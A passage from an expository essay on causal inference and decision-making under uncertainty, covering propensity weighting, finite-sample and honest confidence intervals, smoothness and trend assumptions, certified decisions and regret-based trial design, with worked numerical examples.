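The chances need not be equal, but the analyst has to know what they are. Sävje (2021), in *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness*, stresses that random assignment can still distort a comparison. If a lottery gives healthy people a 90% chance of treatment and sick people a 10% chance, the treated group will do better even if the treatment has no effect. An analyst who knows the lottery's rules can correct for this, but knowing only that there was a lottery is not enough. Sävje concludes that randomization is useful only when investigators know or can reconstruct the assignment process.

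The correction is to divide each treated person's outcome by their probability of treatment, known as the propensity score, add up the results, and divide by the total number of people, treated or not. A treated person who had a 10% chance of treatment then counts ten times, representing themselves and nine similar people whom the lottery left untreated. On average over the lottery, the result equals the average outcome if everyone in the group were treated.

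### When nobody knows the probabilities

In most non-experimental studies, nobody set the probabilities of treatment, so the analyst has to estimate them from recorded characteristics, usually assuming that people with identical records differ in treatment only by chance. In *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) accept that assumption but argue that a gap between these studies and randomized trials remains. They rely on two results that James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published in 1997.

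If at least one recorded characteristic is continuous, no estimator of the average effect is uniformly consistent without further assumptions. Uniform consistency means that for any tolerance there is a sample size that makes errors above that tolerance unlikely under every possible true model. However, an analyst who knows the probabilities has a uniformly consistent estimator and confidence intervals that are valid in finite samples.

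A constructed example shows why the probabilities matter so much. Divide a characteristic x into a billion narrow bins, and consider two possible worlds:

- In half of the bins, scattered without any pattern, the treated outcome is 1 and people have a 90% chance of treatment. In the rest the treated outcome is 0 and the chance is 10%. The true average treated outcome is 0.5.
- Everyone has a 50% chance of treatment, and the treated outcome is 1 in 90% of the bins, again without any pattern. The true average is 0.9.

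If an analyst studies 1,000 people, the chance that at least two of them share a bin is about one in two thousand. In both worlds, about half of the people receive the treatment, and about 90% of those have an outcome of 1. Even with a complete record of x, the analyst cannot tell the worlds apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them. A much larger study would reveal the pattern, but a critic could then suppose a trillion bins.

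An analyst who knows the treatment probabilities can solve the problem without learning how the outcome varies from bin to bin. In the first world, 45% of all the people studied are treated and have an outcome of 1, and dividing by the treatment probability of 0.9 gives 0.5. In the second world, the share is also 45%, but the treatment probability is 0.5, so dividing gives 0.9.

Aronow and colleagues also use simulations to show how much knowing the true probabilities helps in practice. In their reply, *Enough?*, Dimmery and Munger (2025) summarise the simulations as showing that exact knowledge of the probabilities helps more when they are harder to approximate. They describe one of Aronow and colleagues' examples as adversarial because its pattern becomes more complex as the sample grows, so an estimator that has to learn the pattern never catches up.

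There is no reason for natural patterns to become finer whenever a study gets larger. An example of this kind therefore shows that observational studies lack a guarantee, which is a weaker claim than saying they usually go wrong. Aronow and colleagues lean towards the stronger claim when they report that, in their experience, naturally occurring propensity scores often involve many characteristics in complex interactions. Dimmery and Munger, who call the statistical argument unimpeachable, reply that this is intuition and that somebody should collect data on how complex such functions are. They also see a contradiction in claiming both that the functions tend to be complex and that it is hard to tell whether a given one is simple. Both claims can be true, since a researcher may have met many complex cases and still be unable to certify a new one as simple. But the request for data is fair,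 and neither side has supplied much.

### Intervals for experiments of a given size

The finite-sample interval follows from Hoeffding's bound. If everyone's probability of treatment is at least δ, each weighted outcome lies between 0 and 1/δ instead of between 0 and 1, and the bound stretches by the same factor. With probability at least 1 − α, the average treated outcome lies within

weighted average ± (1/δ)·√(ln(2/α) / 2n).

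For 1,000 people and 95% confidence, the margin of error is ±0.086 when the probabilities are near 0.5 and ±0.43 when some are as low as 0.1. The second interval covers most of the scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee holds but is nearly useless.

The cause is that the sample size enters the formula as nδ². With 1,000 people and a probability of 0.1, nδ² is only 10, although about 100 people receive the treatment. Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, show that the loss comes from the method of proof. They raise the effective sample size from nπ² to nπ, where π is the probability of treatment, which matches the intervals that analysts compute from the central limit theorem.

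In their argument, an experimenter who treats exactly 100 of 1,000 people could choose them by putting everyone in random order, dividing them into 100 groups of ten, and treating one person at random in each group. Every possible set of 100 treated people is exactly as likely this way as in a direct draw, so the experimenter doesn't have to carry out the procedure. Within a group, the treated person contributes at most 10 to the weighted sum and the nine untreated people together subtract at most 10, so each group's total lies between −10 and 10.

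The older proof treats all 1,000 people separately and allows each of them to contribute anything from −1.1 to 10, as if everyone in a group could receive the treatment at once. In fact each treated person takes the only place in their group. Using this restriction, Sandoval and colleagues apply Hoeffding's lemma to 100 groups instead of 1,000 individuals. When 1/π is a whole number, their interval for the average treatment effect is

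estimate ± √(2·ln(2/α) / nπ).

| Probability of treatment, n = 1,000 | Older interval for the effect | Interval of Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.17 | ±0.12 |
| 0.1 | ±0.48 | ±0.27 |
| 0.01 | ±4.34 | ±0.86 |

The effect can only lie between −1 and 1, so the older interval in the last row is uninformative. The new one is not much better, because only ten people receive the treatment. Sandoval and colleagues prove that when π is small, no estimator can improve on the rate of 1/√(nπ) by more than a constant factor. They also construct an interval that adapts to the variance in the data. In their simulations with π = 0.1, it is narrower when outcomes cluster near either end of the scale.

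The assumptions are that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same probability of treatment, and one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. The outcomes can be fixed numbers or independent draws from a population. The experimenter can either treat a fixed number of people or make a separate random draw for each person. Separate draws make the interval wider by a factor of about 1.4 for small π. The common probability is the main restriction compared with the earlier interval, which allows the probabilities to vary with people's characteristics.

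Regression can make the estimate more precise here too. The analyst fits one line to the treated group and another to the untreated group, averages each line's predictions over everyone in the experiment, and takes the difference. Lin showed in 2013 that in large samples this is at least as precise as the plain difference between the groups' averages, even if neither relationship is linear. The adjustment only corrects for chance differences between the groups. *The Statistical Compass* warns against relying on it for more than that, because the comparison itself has to come from random assignment.

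### When the assumption is plausible

A design-based guarantee depends on facts about what the researchers did, which are easier to check than assumptions about nature. For example, someone must have recorded the probability of each random choice. Aronow and colleagues suggest that technology companies' recommender systems, which often choose at random what to show each user, could supply these probabilities on a large scale. Dimmery and Munger support publishing them but point out that they may not describe what users saw. Often a model proposes an action with some probability, and separate rules written by engineers then determine whether it goes ahead. The analyst needs the probability that the action was taken, but the log contains the probability that it was proposed.

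Compliance also matters. If a tenth of the people selected for a job-training programme never attend, the random draw still supports a guarantee about the effect of offering the programme. That may be enough for a policymaker deciding whether to offer it. A guarantee about the effect of the training itself would require another assumption about the people who stayed away.

Missing outcomes are worse, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty they cause. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst loses track of 5% of the sample, the full sample average could be anywhere in a range 0.05 wide, whether the sample contains a thousand people or a million.

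The draws must also be independent, or close to it. Hoeffding's bound still holds when people are drawn without replacement, but drawing whole villages can widen the margin. An analyst might pick 20 villages at random and interview 50 people in each. In the extreme case where everyone in a village has the same outcome, those 1,000 interviews provide only 20 independent observations, and the margin is 0.30 instead of 0.043.

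Even a perfect experiment gives a guarantee only about the group it randomly selected from. Random assignment among volunteers supports conclusions about those volunteers, but the policymaker's target distribution may be a whole country. According to Dimmery and Munger, extending the guarantee further would also require randomly selecting the people, the place, the version of the treatment and the date. Researchers can sometimes select people and places at random, but not the date, because every experiment takes place before the decision it is supposed to inform.

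## The view that theory must limit the possible relationships

An experimenter cannot randomly sample next year's applicants or the residents of a district that refused to take part. A policymaker deciding about these people needs some belief about how their outcomes relate to those of the people in the sample. Many economists want theory to supply that belief. A strong enough theory restores the guarantee even when the sample is not random.

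*Explaining Models*, by Yang and colleagues, briefly discusses the value of theory to a policymaker who cares about whoever fares worst under the treatment rather than about the average. Theorem 4 shows that no explanation helps this policymaker if every bounded measurable function might be the true model. But if theory implies that the treatment effect never decreases with some demographic variable, they write, a useful explanation may exist.

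They don't work out the example, but it is easy to do with a variable x that runs from 0 to 1. The person who gains least has x = 0, so the explanation has to reveal the effect at that input. A least-squares line doesn't, because the value at a single input has no influence on the line, and the effect at 0 could be arbitrarily low. A line through the two end points of the function does. For an effect of x², that line is x, which correctly gives 0 at x = 0, while the least-squares line x − 1/6 gives −1/6. Drawing a line through the end points also meets the two conditions that Yang and colleagues place on explainers. But that line would mislead someone who cares about the average effect, since x averages 1/2 and x² averages 1/3. The theory therefore affects which explanation the analyst should give, as well as what the reader can conclude from it.

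For averages estimated from a sample, Yang and colleagues say only that assumptions about the form of the relationship can help. How much they help depends on the assumption.

### A limit on steepness

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input. For such a function, one sampled person's output is roughly what people with similar inputs would get.

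To get from neighbours to averages, picture the sample as 100 piles of sand, one at each sampled input, and imagine moving the sand until it has the shape of the target distribution. The Wasserstein distance W between the two distributions is the average distance the sand has to travel under the most economical plan. A grain that moves from x to x′ changes its output by at most L·|x − x′|, so the average output over all the grains changes by at most L·W. That average equals the sample average before the move and the population average after it. Therefore

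|sample average − population average| ≤ L·W.

Suppose the target distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and the analyst samples the midpoints of 100 equal intervals. Points in the target are between 0 and 0.005 from the nearest sampled midpoint, and 0.0025 away on average. With L = 1, the error is therefore at most 0.0025. A sawtooth function that reaches its lowest value at every sampled midpoint and rises with slope 1 on both sides has exactly this error, so the bound cannot be improved.

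The bound holds with certainty and needs no random draw. Hoeffding's bound for 100 random draws was 0.136, and it failed up to 5% of the time.

The formula also covers samples with gaps. In an earlier example, the sample was spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 and missed the top tenth of the population. Stretching that sample over the whole interval moves its points by 0.05 on average. The parabola x² has a slope of at most 2, so its sample average of 0.27 is off by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the true average lies between 0.17 and 0.37. It is 0.333. The function that dropped by 10 at x = 0.9 gave the same sample, but any finite L rules it out because it jumps.

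All of this assumes that the analyst observes f(x) itself. If outcomes are noisy, L limits only the average outcome at each input, and the analyst needs a further assumption about the noise. A limit on L does not rule out a rare harm unrelated to any recorded characteristic.

A reader of a regression table who knows the average input can recover the sample average from the line, but cannot work out W, even if they also know the standard deviation of the inputs. If half of the sample sits at 0.211 and half at 0.789, the mean and standard deviation are the same as in the uniform population, but W is 0.128, about fifty times as large as for the evenly spaced sample. To pass the guarantee on to the reader, the analyst has to report W or the inputs themselves. W does not depend on the outcomes, so the analyst can calculate it before collecting them.

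### Many inputs

The bound is much weaker with ten inputs than with one. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and the analyst samples every combination of four positions along each, the sample has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 points. The average person is still about 0.23 from the nearest point, so with L = 1 the error can be 0.23.

Arranging the points better would hardly reduce W. If a million equal balls have the same total volume as the ten-dimensional cube, each has a radius of about 0.229, and the average distance from its centre to a point inside it is about 0.21. No placement of a million points can bring W below that average. W shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/10, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many points.

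Armstrong and Kolesár (2017, published in *Econometrica* in 2021), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, find the same rate for estimates of treatment effects. If people differ in p continuous characteristics and the analyst assumes only a limit on steepness, the margin of error of a guaranteed interval cannot shrink faster than n to the power −1/p. The familiar rate of 1/√n is then possible only with one or two characteristics. To reach it with more, the analyst has to limit derivatives of order p/2 or higher. For ten characteristics that means at least a fifth derivative, and it is hard to imagine a theory of earnings that would restrict one.

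### A known direction

Theory may instead specify the direction of the relationship. Suppose the output never decreases as x increases and always lies between 0 and 1, but may jump. The analyst again samples the 100 midpoints.

The sample average can be too high only because the function can be lower to the left of each midpoint than at the midpoint itself. It is lower by at most the amount it rises across that half-interval, which is 0.005 wide, so each interval adds at most 0.005 times that rise to the overstatement. The rises sum to at most 1, so the total overstatement is at most 0.005. The same argument for the right halves shows that the sample average is too low by at most 0.005.

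The limit on the range is necessary here. A function that is 0 up to 0.995 and K above it never decreases, and its sample average is 0, but its population average is 0.005K, which can be made as large as one likes by increasing K. Similarly, a function that is −K below 0.005 and 0 from there up has a population average of −0.005K, which can be made as low as one likes.

The analyst can sometimes establish the range by sampling both ends. With 101 points evenly spaced from 0 to 1, every unsampled output lies between two observed ones, so the true average must lie in a band whose width is 0.01 times the observed rise from f(0) to f(1). If the outputs rise from 0.3 to 0.4, the band is 0.001 wide.

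Knowing only the direction of the relationship can also be enough to make a decision, depending on who is missing from the sample. If the sample covers everyone below 0.9 and the output never decreases, the missing tenth do at least as well as anyone in the sample. The true average is then at least the sample average of 0.27, so if the outcome without treatment is 0.2, a policymaker can introduce the treatment without knowing the relationship's steepness or range. If the missing people were at the bottom instead, the true average could be below the sample average.

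### Intervals that allow for the worst function

Armstrong and Kolesár turn a limit on steepness into a procedure for noisy data. The analyst chooses a measure of distance between people and a constant C, which corresponds to L. The estimate is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. For any set of weights, a computer finds the largest bias that a function within the limit could cause. Although there are infinitely many such functions, this is feasible because the bias depends only on their values for the people in the sample, with and without treatment. Any values that respect the limit for every pair of those people belong to some function that respects it everywhere.

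The interval then has to allow for both the bias and the noise. A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If the largest possible bias is b standard errors and b is at least 1.5, Armstrong and Kolesár's interval extends about b + 1.645 standard errors either way, and they choose the weights that make it shortest. Statisticians call an interval honest if it contains the truth with the stated probability under every function in the assumed class. These intervals are honest in samples of any size if the noise is normal with known variance, and approximately honest in large samples otherwise.

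Armstrong and Kolesár apply the method to the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American job-training programme of the 1970s. A lottery assigned 185 men to training. For comparison, the analysis uses 2,490 men from a household survey who had no part in the lottery. The outcome is earnings in 1978. With C = 1, the limits on how expected earnings can vary are:

- $150 for each year of age and $600 for each year of schooling;
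- $2,500 for being Black, Hispanic or married;
- 50 cents for each dollar earned in 1974 and in 1975, plus a small jump for having worked at all in either year.

The analysis also assumes that trained and untrained men with the same records differ only by chance, and a limit on steepness cannot replace that assumption.

| Average effect on | Comparison group | Basis of the interval | 95% interval |
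|---|---|---|---|
| Trained men | Men the lottery left out | Random assignment | $1,794 ± $1,315 |
| Trained men | Men the lottery left out | C = 1 | $1,623 ± $2,411 |
| Trained men | Survey | C = 1 | about $1,000 ± $4,100 |
| Everyone in both groups | Survey | C = 1 | −$9,740 ± $17,060 |

The ±$4,100 is approximate, based on Armstrong and Kolesár's results for a less efficient estimator. For the same experiment, knowledge of the lottery gives a much narrower interval than the limit on steepness does. The third row has no lottery, and its interval easily includes zero. Armstrong and Kolesár conclude that reproducing the experimental result from the survey data requires substantially stronger smoothness assumptions.

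The last row comes closest to the policymaker's problem of a target population unlike the sample. The trained men had less schooling and lower earnings than most men in the survey, so the estimate has to extrapolate the effect of training to men who resemble none of the trainees. The method can extrapolate to any known target distribution, even one that doesn't overlap with the sample. The guarantee here is finite, which is impossible without assumptions (Theorem 3), but the interval runs from about −$27,000 to $7,000, so it doesn't help decide whether to train everyone.

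### Limits on departures from parallel trends

Economists often evaluate a policy using a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in the average outcome where the policy applied and subtract the change where it did not. The result equals the effect of the policy plus any difference in how the two groups would have changed without the policy. Analysts usually assume that this difference is zero, an assumption called parallel trends, but the way the data arose does not guarantee this.

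Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth limit the difference in trends between the groups instead of assuming it is zero. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the field, says they start from the intuition that trends after the policy cannot differ too much from trends before it. One version of the limit allows a departure from parallel trends after the policy of up to M times the largest departure before it. Suppose the gap between the groups grew by 2 in the year before the policy, and the estimated effect is 5. With M = 1, the true effect lies between 3 and 7, and the range reaches zero at M = 2.5.

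A different version limits how sharply the trend can bend. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that M = 0 then means the gap would have kept growing in a straight line, which gives an effect of 5 − 2 = 3. A positive M allows bounded departures from the line, so the effect lies within M of 3. With M = 0, the other version gives an effect of 5 instead of 3.

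These figures leave out noise, which the published method accounts for. Analysts used to test whether the earlier trends differed significantly and proceed if they did not, but noisy data pass this test easily. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Rambachan and Roth's intervals instead tend to widen when the earlier difference is uncertain.

The approach is now common. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026), for example, uses the version that compares departures with the largest earlier one. It starts from a positive estimated effect after hospitalization and calculates intervals for M = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. If the interval for M = 1 included zero, a departure no bigger than one already seen before hospitalization could account for the whole estimate.

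*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) objects that such an analysis can make a conclusion look robust when another plausible assumption about trends would overturn it. Suppose both groups' outcomes rise by 2 a year before the policy and by 6 in the year after it. The earlier trends are exactly parallel, so the largest earlier departure is zero, and so is every multiple M of it. If noise is negligible, the analyst reports no effect at any M. But if the treated group would have kept to its own earlier trend, the policy raised its outcome by 4. The comparison group's sudden departure from its own earlier trend is a warning sign, but varying M does not reveal it. *Beyond Pretrends* instead proposes measuring how much conclusions disagree under different trend assumptions.

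That criticism seems fair. The limit restricts only one kind of departure, and the analyst still has to argue that this is the kind to worry about.

### Why analysts cannot estimate the limit

The data give only a lower bound on L. If two sampled inputs are 0.01 apart and their noiseless outputs differ by 0.05, L is at least 5, but it could be any amount larger because the function can be arbitrarily steep between sampled inputs.

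Mark Low proved in 1997 that, in an important class of problems, an interval cannot be short when the relationship looks smooth and long when it looks rough without missing the truth too often. Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, extend the result to many more. Some rough functions produce data that look almost the same as data from a smooth one. An interval that becomes short whenever the data look smooth will also be short under those rough functions, and will miss the truth too often.

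Suppose that expected earnings in the job-training data depended only on training, which is the smoothest possible case. According to Armstrong and Kolesár, an interval designed to exploit this, but still honest for every function with C = 1, would on average be less than 3% shorter than the fixed-length interval. In other applications, a 95% interval designed this way can be at most 28.3% shorter. An analyst who gets a much shorter interval by estimating C from the data has given up the guarantee for some of the functions that C = 1 allows.

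The proof requires a class of functions that is convex, meaning that a blend of any two members is also a member, and that contains −f whenever it contains f. A limit on steepness satisfies both conditions. A known direction does not satisfy the second, since −f decreases if f increases. Armstrong and Kolesár accept that some adjustment to the data may be possible in that case. With the 101 evenly spaced points, for example, the band for the average is narrower when the observed outputs rise less.

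The set of relationships that theory allows may also not be convex. For example, theory may imply that an effect either increases or decreases with age, but not which, and a weighted average of an increasing function and a decreasing one may be neither. *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* shows that for some nonconvex sets, confidence intervals centered on weighted sums of outcomes can be much longer than the best available ones.

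### Reporting a range of limits

Since nobody can estimate C, Armstrong and Kolesár recommend reporting intervals for a range of its values. The reader can then find the value at which the conclusion changes and judge whether the relationship could be that steep.

This can work well with a single input. Suppose the 100 evenly spaced people have an average outcome of 0.3 when treated, and the untreated outcome is known to be 0.2. The error is at most 0.0025·L, so introducing the treatment is the right decision for any L below 40. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, a slope of 40 would mean that the outcome could go from worst to best within a fortieth of the range of x. A policymaker can rule out a slope that steep without a precise theory. With the million points in ten dimensions, the same conclusion is safe only for L below about 0.4, and a reader would need good evidence to accept so small a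 limit.

In the job-training data, the estimated effect stays between $940 and $1,150 for every value of C from 0.2 upwards that Armstrong and Kolesár consider. That stability could easily mislead, because the interval around the estimate keeps widening as C increases. When C is below 0.1, the method hardly corrects for differences between the trainees and the survey men, and the estimate moves towards the raw difference in earnings, which is negative.

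In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more. He criticises researchers who adopt untenably strong assumptions to obtain a single estimate and then present the policy that looks best under it as optimal. A range of limits shows this tradeoff, since each smaller value of C gives a shorter interval but requires a stronger assumption.

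The law ranks two assumptions only when one implies the other. For example, assuming a slope of at most 1 is stronger than assuming a slope of at most 2, and so less credible. The law can't rank "the effect never decreases with schooling" against "nobody's refusal biased the sample"; which is more credible depends on the programme and the people. Analysts who consider a range of limits must also decide where it ends. Armstrong and Kolesár want them to use knowledge of the specific problem to decide which values are plausible, so the analysis still relies on a judgement that the data could not supply.

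### When theory supplies the limit

Some limits follow from definitions. The share of trainees who have found a job within x months of finishing must lie between 0 and 1 and cannot fall as x grows. Other limits follow from modest assumptions about behaviour. If a person who would accept a job at one wage would also accept it at a higher wage, the share who accept cannot fall as the wage rises. Claims about how a treatment effect varies with age or schooling usually have weaker theoretical support. Older trainees might gain more from a course because they have more experience to build on, or less because employers prefer younger applicants.

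Theory can also show that the smoothness assumption is false. If a benefit stops at a certain income, outcomes may jump there, and a limit on how steeply they can change across that threshold would rule out a jump that the rules cause. An analyst who knows the rules can allow a jump at that income and assume smoothness on either side.

In the job-training study, the limits for C = 1 listed above rest on judgements about earnings, and Armstrong and Kolesár check those for age and schooling against the 1980 census. A common alternative, chosen for convenience, is to divide each characteristic by its standard deviation in the data, which requires no such judgement. They point out in the published supplement that this allows a much larger earnings gap for Hispanic men than for Black men. A yes-or-no characteristic has a small standard deviation when few people have it, so the limit depends on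 how rare the group is in the data, which no theory of wages would suggest.

The scaling also allows past earnings only a very small effect on later earnings. To allow a one-to-one effect, Armstrong and Kolesár have to raise C to 10.1, and the interval for the effect on the trained men becomes $1,720 ± $7,630. The interval is this wide largely because the same C also allows relationships that nobody believes in, such as an earnings gap of about $55,000 between Hispanic and otherwise identical non-Hispanic men, in a study where the trained men earned $6,400 on average.

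The same question applies to the limits on trends. M = 1 is a natural value to report, but it is justified only if the same forces that separated the groups before the policy would have separated them afterwards. Slow changes in population or industry might well meet this condition. If a recession began in the same year as the policy and hit one group harder, the earlier years are a poor guide to M.

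## The view that the error should be reported with the explanation

Analysts rarely publish a regression line without standard errors or confidence intervals, which indicate how large the line's sampling error may be. Some statisticians and economists want decision makers to act on that margin of error. In their approach, the analyst reports a set of possibilities large enough to allow for the sampling error, and the decision maker chooses the action whose worst result within the set is least bad.

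### More populations than coefficients

The most serious obstacle to this approach is Theorem 5 of Yang and colleagues. Suppose the policymaker does not know which distribution of inputs to average over. They consider a set of distributions that includes every blend of its members, and judge each action by its lowest average payoff across these distributions and all the possible true models that fit the explanation. If the set of distributions has more dimensions than the set of intelligible models, no explainer can improve the guarantee for any action. As in Theorem 3, the payoff is separable and any bounded measurable function may be the true model.

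The dimension of the set is the largest number of distributions that can be chosen from it so that none is a weighted combination of the others. A straight line has two coefficients, so it can match the average under two such distributions but not three. For example, the parabola x² and its least-squares line x − 1/6 both average 1/3 when inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. If the target population instead has more people at the high end, with density 2x, both average 1/2. The averages still agree because the ratio of the two densities, 2x, is itself a straight line, the harmless case noted earlier.

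If a third possible population has density 3x², the parabola averages 0.6 there and the line averages 0.583. Other functions with the same least-squares line average 0.583 + c/60, where c can be any number, so treating has no guaranteed minimum. An analyst could draw the line differently to get the third population right, but would then get one of the first two wrong, because a line's two coefficients cannot match three unrelated averages. A polynomial with more coefficients would cover more populations, but a set such as "every distribution within 1% of the sampling distribution" has infinitely many dimensions, so no finite number of coefficients would cover it.

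No explainer helps a policymaker who cares about the worst input, however many coefficients the explanation has, because any output value is consistent with the explanation at all but finitely many inputs (Theorem 4). This holds even if the payoff is not separable, as long as each action's payoff depends on a single output.

### What a limit on outcomes changes

Theorems 4 and 5 both allow outputs of any size. If outputs must instead lie between −1 and 1, the functions that fit the line x − 1/6 average between 0.414 and 0.700 in the third population. The lowest average comes from a function that equals 1 between about 0.23 and 0.90 and −1 everywhere else. The average is then at least 1/3 in all three populations and in every blend of them, so a policymaker with an untreated outcome of 0.2 can introduce the treatment whichever of the three is the target.

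A limit on outcomes also helps when the set has infinitely many dimensions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If it is at most 0.01, replacing at most 1% of one distribution turns it into the other, so their average outcomes differ by at most 0.02, as in the earlier case of corrupted sampling.

The 0.01 has to apply to the distribution from which the analyst drew the sample, because the finite sample itself has a total variation distance of 1 from any continuous population. The policymaker therefore needs a second allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 random draws, Hoeffding's bound gives 0.086 on this scale, which brings the total margin to 0.106.

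### Certified decisions

*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) proposes that an analyst report a recommended action together with an upper bound on its loss, called a P-certificate. The analyst calculates the bound from the data, and it must hold with at least a stated probability, such as 95%, under every possibility the statistical assumptions allow.

An analyst needs only a 95% confidence set to recommend an action with a bound on its loss. For each action, the analyst finds the largest loss under any possibility in the set, then recommends the action for which this loss is smallest. The set contains the truth at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the recommended action's actual loss is no greater than the largest loss found for it.

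Andrews and Chen also prove that certificates derived this way can be at least as tight as those from any other method. Given a certified decision from another method, an analyst can form the set of all possibilities under which the recommended action's loss stays within the reported bound. Because the bound holds at least 95% of the time, this set contains the truth at least that often, so it is a confidence set. Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over this set gives a bound at least as tight as the original.

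The proof does not show which confidence set is best or how much confidence to demand. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) suggests dropping the habit of fixing the confidence level in advance, which it compares to fixing the error rate of a hypothesis test.

Suppose the 95% interval for the benefit of a treatment runs from −0.05 to 0.25. Treating loses at most 0.05, and not treating forgoes at most 0.25. A policymaker who wants to limit regret therefore treats, with a certificate of 0.05. If the estimate is normally distributed, a 99% interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.30. The policymaker would still treat, but the certificate would double to about 0.10. With symmetric intervals like these, the choice depends only on whether the estimate is positive.

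A policymaker who instead wants to limit losses relative to the present situation would not treat, because treating might lose 0.05 and not treating changes nothing. Andrews and Chen show that the best certified rule for this aim is to treat only if a one-sided lower bound is above zero, which amounts to requiring a statistically significant benefit. Whether a policymaker should wait for significance therefore depends on whether they count a forgone benefit as a loss.

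A policymaker can use a certificate without following the analysis behind it. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a familiar alternative has a known loss of 0.3. If the policymaker adopts the recommendation only when its certificate is 0.3 or lower, the expected loss is at most 0.335, because the certificate fails at most 5% of the time and a failure adds at most 0.7 to the loss. The policymaker still has to believe the certificate, and Andrews and Chen suggest that an analyst could back it with insurance when losses are in money. Before anyone sees the data, the analyst would offer to pay 1 if the loss exceeds the certificate, for a premium of 0.05.

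### Regret and the size of a trial

An analyst can also calculate the largest expected regret before collecting any data and use it to decide how much to collect. Manski and Tetenov (2015) do this for randomized medical trials in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*. They assume that the trial draws its subjects at random from the people to be treated, that outcomes have known limits, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. They place no other restriction on how people respond.

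After the trial, the policymaker chooses the treatment with the highest average outcome. With two treatments, n subjects on each, and outcomes between 0 and 1, expected regret is at most 0.429/√n. This is √2 times the earlier bound for a policymaker who already knows the untreated outcome, because both averages are now uncertain. With T treatments, one bound on expected regret is √(ln T / n), which grows slowly as treatments are added.

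Manski and Tetenov apply such a bound to a 1993 trial of seven drug treatments for hypertension, which measured the share of patients who reached a blood-pressure threshold. The trial's researchers regarded a difference of 0.15 in that share as clinically important. By Manski and Tetenov's calculation, 81 patients per drug would have been enough to keep expected regret within 0.15, and the trial had between 178 and 188 per drug.

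For two treatments that either succeed or fail, they also calculate the exact number of subjects needed per treatment:

| Largest expected regret allowed | Choose the higher average | Adopt the new treatment only if a 5% test favours it | General bound for the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 1,840 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 74 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 9 |

The 1 in the last row is surprisingly small, but it is easy to check. If each treatment is tried on one patient, the whole population then gets the treatment that succeeds, or is divided equally between the two if the results are the same. When the success rates differ by Δ, the expected share of people who get the worse treatment is (1 − Δ)/2. Expected regret is therefore Δ(1 − Δ)/2, which is never more than 0.125. Dividing the population equally without any trial could have a regret of 0.5. A regret of 0.15 is a lax standard,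 so one patient per treatment is enough to meet it.

The rule based on a test needs many more subjects because it keeps the old treatment unless the evidence against it is strong. When the new treatment is only slightly better, the test usually fails to detect the improvement. This caution makes sense if wrongly adopting a treatment is worse than wrongly rejecting one, but Manski and Tetenov's criterion gives the same loss of welfare the same weight in both cases. A regulator who weighs the two errors differently would have to build that difference into the payoffs.

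The chosen limit on regret matters at least as much as the rule. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) says clinical researchers concerned with patient care should choose that limit.

### Choosing among treatment rules

A policymaker deciding whom to treat has to choose a rule, such as "treat everyone with less than twelve years of schooling". In 2018, Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov studied a method that selects the rule with the highest estimated welfare. If outcomes are bounded, the analyst knows each person's probability of treatment, and the set of candidate rules is not too complex, the expected welfare shortfall from the best candidate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

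Suppose, for example, that an analyst is choosing among 100 rules using an experiment that assigns each of 1,000 randomly drawn people to treatment with probability 1/2, and that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The analyst estimates each rule's welfare from the people whose assignment happened to match the rule, counting each of them twice. By Hoeffding's bound, all 100 estimates are within 0.129 of the truth with 95% probability. The rule with the highest estimate then falls short of the best rule on the list by at most 0.258, because its welfare may be overestimated by up to 0.129 and the best rule's underestimated by as much. Quadrupling the sample would halve this bound. The guarantee compares the chosen rule only with others on the list, all of which might be poor.

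The highest of many estimates tends to be too high, so a policymaker who also wants to know how well the chosen rule will do needs a correction. Andrews and Chen show that choosing the rule with the highest lower bound, which is its estimate minus its margin of error, gives a guarantee at least as good as choosing the highest estimate and then subtracting its margin, and sometimes better. For example, a rule with an estimate of 0.30 and a margin of 0.15 guarantees only 0.15, while a rule with an estimate of 0.28 and a margin of 0.05 guarantees 0.23.

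*Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) proposes a rule that has favourable regret properties and also provides a lower confidence bound on welfare. The bound holds with exactly the stated probability if the estimates are normally distributed, and with approximately that probability otherwise.

### How large to make the set

In distributionally robust optimisation, the analyst considers every distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of the sample and selects the action with the highest worst-case average payoff. The guarantee depends on how the analyst sets the radius.

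One option is to make the set large enough to contain the population with 95% probability. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst uses the Wasserstein distance between distributions. The distance between the sample and the population is then at most the largest difference between the shares of each that fall below any given outcome. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, limits this difference to √(ln 40 / (2n)) with 95% probability, so the analyst can use that bound as the set's radius. For 1,000 draws the radius is 0.043, and if the sample average is 0.3, the lowest average within the set is 0.257.

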